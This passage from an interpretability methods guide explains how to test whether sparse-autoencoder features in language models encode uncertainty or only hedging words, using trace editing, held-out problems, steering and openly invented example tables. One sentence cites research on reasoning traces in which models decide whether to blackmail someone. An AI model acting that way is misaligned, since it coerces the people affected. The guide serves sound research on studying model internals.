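That text should contain no other hedges, because traces from problems the model is unsure about would usually contain more of them. If the researcher has to replace a hedged sentence, it's better to sample new versions from the model than to write one by hand. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into traces in which models were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the next part of the trace 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model itself had produced at that point.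 Irrelevant additions are especially easy for models to detect. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models that knew about the edit located an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but located a paraphrased step less than 10% of the time.

Paraphrasing a whole trace is less conspicuous but can change much more than the wording. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had a language model rewrite partial traces. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from 15.3% to 6.8%, and was still only 7.6% after the reasoning models resumed. Most models also wrote shorter traces and were correct less often.

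The researcher therefore samples 20 new answers after every edit, as in the adapted token injection test. If either version of a problem no longer fits its cell, the researcher has to drop both, since dropping only one would undo the matching. The results then apply only to problems where the model's uncertainty doesn't depend on that one word.

### Choosing the token and holding out problems

The table above uses the activation on "Maybe" or "So". A common alternative is to take the highest activation anywhere in the trace, but then the choice of token depends on the feature being measured. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAEs from the same starting weights on Gemma-2-2B activations. Any two of them agreed on a feature's most active token only 13.9% of the time. Noël also switched features off to measure their effects. Most of the apparent disagreement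 between SAEs about individual features disappeared once these measurements used the same tokens.

A second reading at the end of the sentence shows whether the activation outlasts the word, as B's should on the unsure problems.

Finally, the table must use problems that played no part in selecting the features, so the data has to be split by problem rather than by trace. Guo and colleagues, for example, kept 1,755 prompts apart from the 7,063 they used for selection. Suppose a researcher instead tests 200 candidate features on 120 problems and reports the largest uncertainty effect from those same problems. Even if none of the features had any real effect, the largest would be about 0.5 on average, because the expected maximum of 200 draws from a normal distribution centered on zero is 2.75 standard errors.

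Each row below changes one thing about the test:

| Feature and mistake | Hedged, unsure | Hedged, sure | Plain, unsure | Plain, sure | Wording | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no mistake | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.45 | 0.25 |
| A, unsure problems are harder | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 3.45 | 1.45 |
| A, selected on the same problems | 4.25 | 3.45 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 3.45 | 0.75 |
| B, no mistake | 2.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
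| B, no new answers after editing | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.45 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| B, highest activation in the trace | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

In the row with harder problems, difficulty adds 1.2 to A's activation, which makes A's uncertainty effect almost as large as B's. In the row on selection, chance adds 0.5 in A's favor, so its confidence interval would no longer include zero.

For B, the row on editing shows what happens if paraphrasing made the model sure on half of the problems in the plain, unsure cell. The mean there falls to halfway between 2.2 and 0.7, so B seems more sensitive to wording and shows a false interaction of 0.75. In the last row, nearly every trace contains a moment of doubt, even if the model ends up sure. The highest activation comes from that moment in all four cells, so most of B's uncertainty effect disappears.

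### Adding a steering result

Even a perfect table of activations can't show what the features do. Guo and colleagues prove that activations and outputs recorded on ordinary prompts generally don't determine the effect of an intervention, because an edit can move the residual stream in directions in which it never varies on those prompts. In one example, which they chose after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while setting the feature ranked 23rd to zero raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

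The researcher therefore takes 200 new partial traces on which the model is moderately unsure, edits each feature in both directions, and compares the results with those for random directions of the same size. These results are invented too:

| Edit | Hedging words per 1,000 tokens | Traces with a recheck, hedging words blocked | Agreement when answering immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 30% | 0.70 |
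| Random directions | 13 | 31% | 0.69 |
| Amplify A | 31 | 32% | 0.70 |
| Suppress A | 5 | 29% | 0.70 |
| Amplify B | 18 | 52% | 0.55 |
| Suppress B | 9 | 19% | 0.81 |

Amplifying A more than doubles the number of hedging words, but when the researcher blocks those words, it adds only two percentage points to the share of traces with a recheck, with a standard error of about 4.6 points. Amplifying B adds 22 points and also spreads out the answers when the model has to answer without writing anything more. Suppressing B has the opposite effects, which suggests that the model relies on B at its normal strength. B could still work like an entropy neuron and flatten every output distribution, so the researcher should rule that out too.

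Mazzaccara and colleagues selected 20 features for uncertainty in Qwen3-4B, partly because they promoted "might" and "could". The features came from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Suppressing all 20 features removed expressions of uncertainty from stories where the model had used them correctly, while suppressing random features had almost no effect. Amplifying the 20 features turned 30 of 82 overconfident answers into "I don't know", so they affect more than the two words used to select them. But when the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, amplifying them lowered only one of 241 wrong ratings of 5.

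Mazzaccara and colleagues suggest that the ratings barely moved because the model already gave 5 a probability of about 95%. The features may also control how the model expresses uncertainty in words, not its assessment of the answer. The researchers amplified the features only on stories the model had got wrong, so the reported rise in abstention accuracy from 72.7% to 82.7% leaves out any correct answers that the same edit would have spoiled. They also turned off the model's reasoning mode.

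### The verdict

Feature A responds to hedging words and promotes them. "Uncertainty" is the wrong label for it, although it may still respond slightly to uncertainty. This doesn't show that the model as a whole lacks a representation of uncertainty. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that single neurons, or even sets of neurons, generally don't carry the representations in a neural network, and the same could be true of SAE features.

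Feature B carries information about the model's own uncertainty that the wording doesn't explain, and changing B changes how sure the model is. This is almost enough to say that B represents uncertainty, but the evidence has two gaps. First, all of B's results could come from one kind of problem. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require a belief-like representation to be accurate, coherent, uniform across domains and used by the model, and they treat all four as matters of degree. The same standard is reasonable for uncertainty. Second, the researcher still has to run Harding's test for misrepresentation, using problems where B is active even though the model is sure of its answer.

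### What each pattern of results allows

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by whether they concern associations, the effects of interventions, or what would have happened in a particular case. They checked 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers against the evidence for them, and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allows. They think steering shows that a direction can be used to control a behavior, which is weaker than showing that the model represents the concept.

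Claims about a single trace are even harder to support. If a trace contains a recheck and a new run with B suppressed doesn't, the difference may be due to random sampling. Comparing many runs from the same point, with and without B suppressed, can show how much B changes the chance of a recheck, but not that B caused the one in the original trace.

The table below runs roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest. Each claim covers only the model, SAE and kinds of problem tested.

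| Pattern of results | Strongest claim allowed |
|---|---|
| Top examples contain hedging words, with no further tests | "Is most active near hedging words in these texts" |
| Large wording effect on held-out problems, little or no uncertainty effect | "Responds to these words" |
| The same, and amplifying it adds hedges but no rechecks when hedging words are blocked (feature A) | "Responds to these words and promotes them" |
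| Uncertainty effect in both wordings, but problems not matched for difficulty and length | "Correlates with the model's uncertainty on these problems" |
| No uncertainty effect, but steering changes the spread of immediate answers more than random directions do | "Can be used to change how sure the model is" |
| Strong interaction on matched, held-out problems (feature C) | "Separates hedges that reflect uncertainty from habitual ones" |
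| Uncertainty effect in both wordings on matched, held-out problems | "Carries information about the model's own uncertainty beyond the wording" |
| The same, and amplifying and suppressing it change answers and rechecks in opposite directions (feature B) | "Carries information about the model's own uncertainty and affects how sure the model is" |
| The same across several subjects, and mistaken activations cause needless rechecks that suppression prevents | "Represents and uses the model's own uncertainty" |
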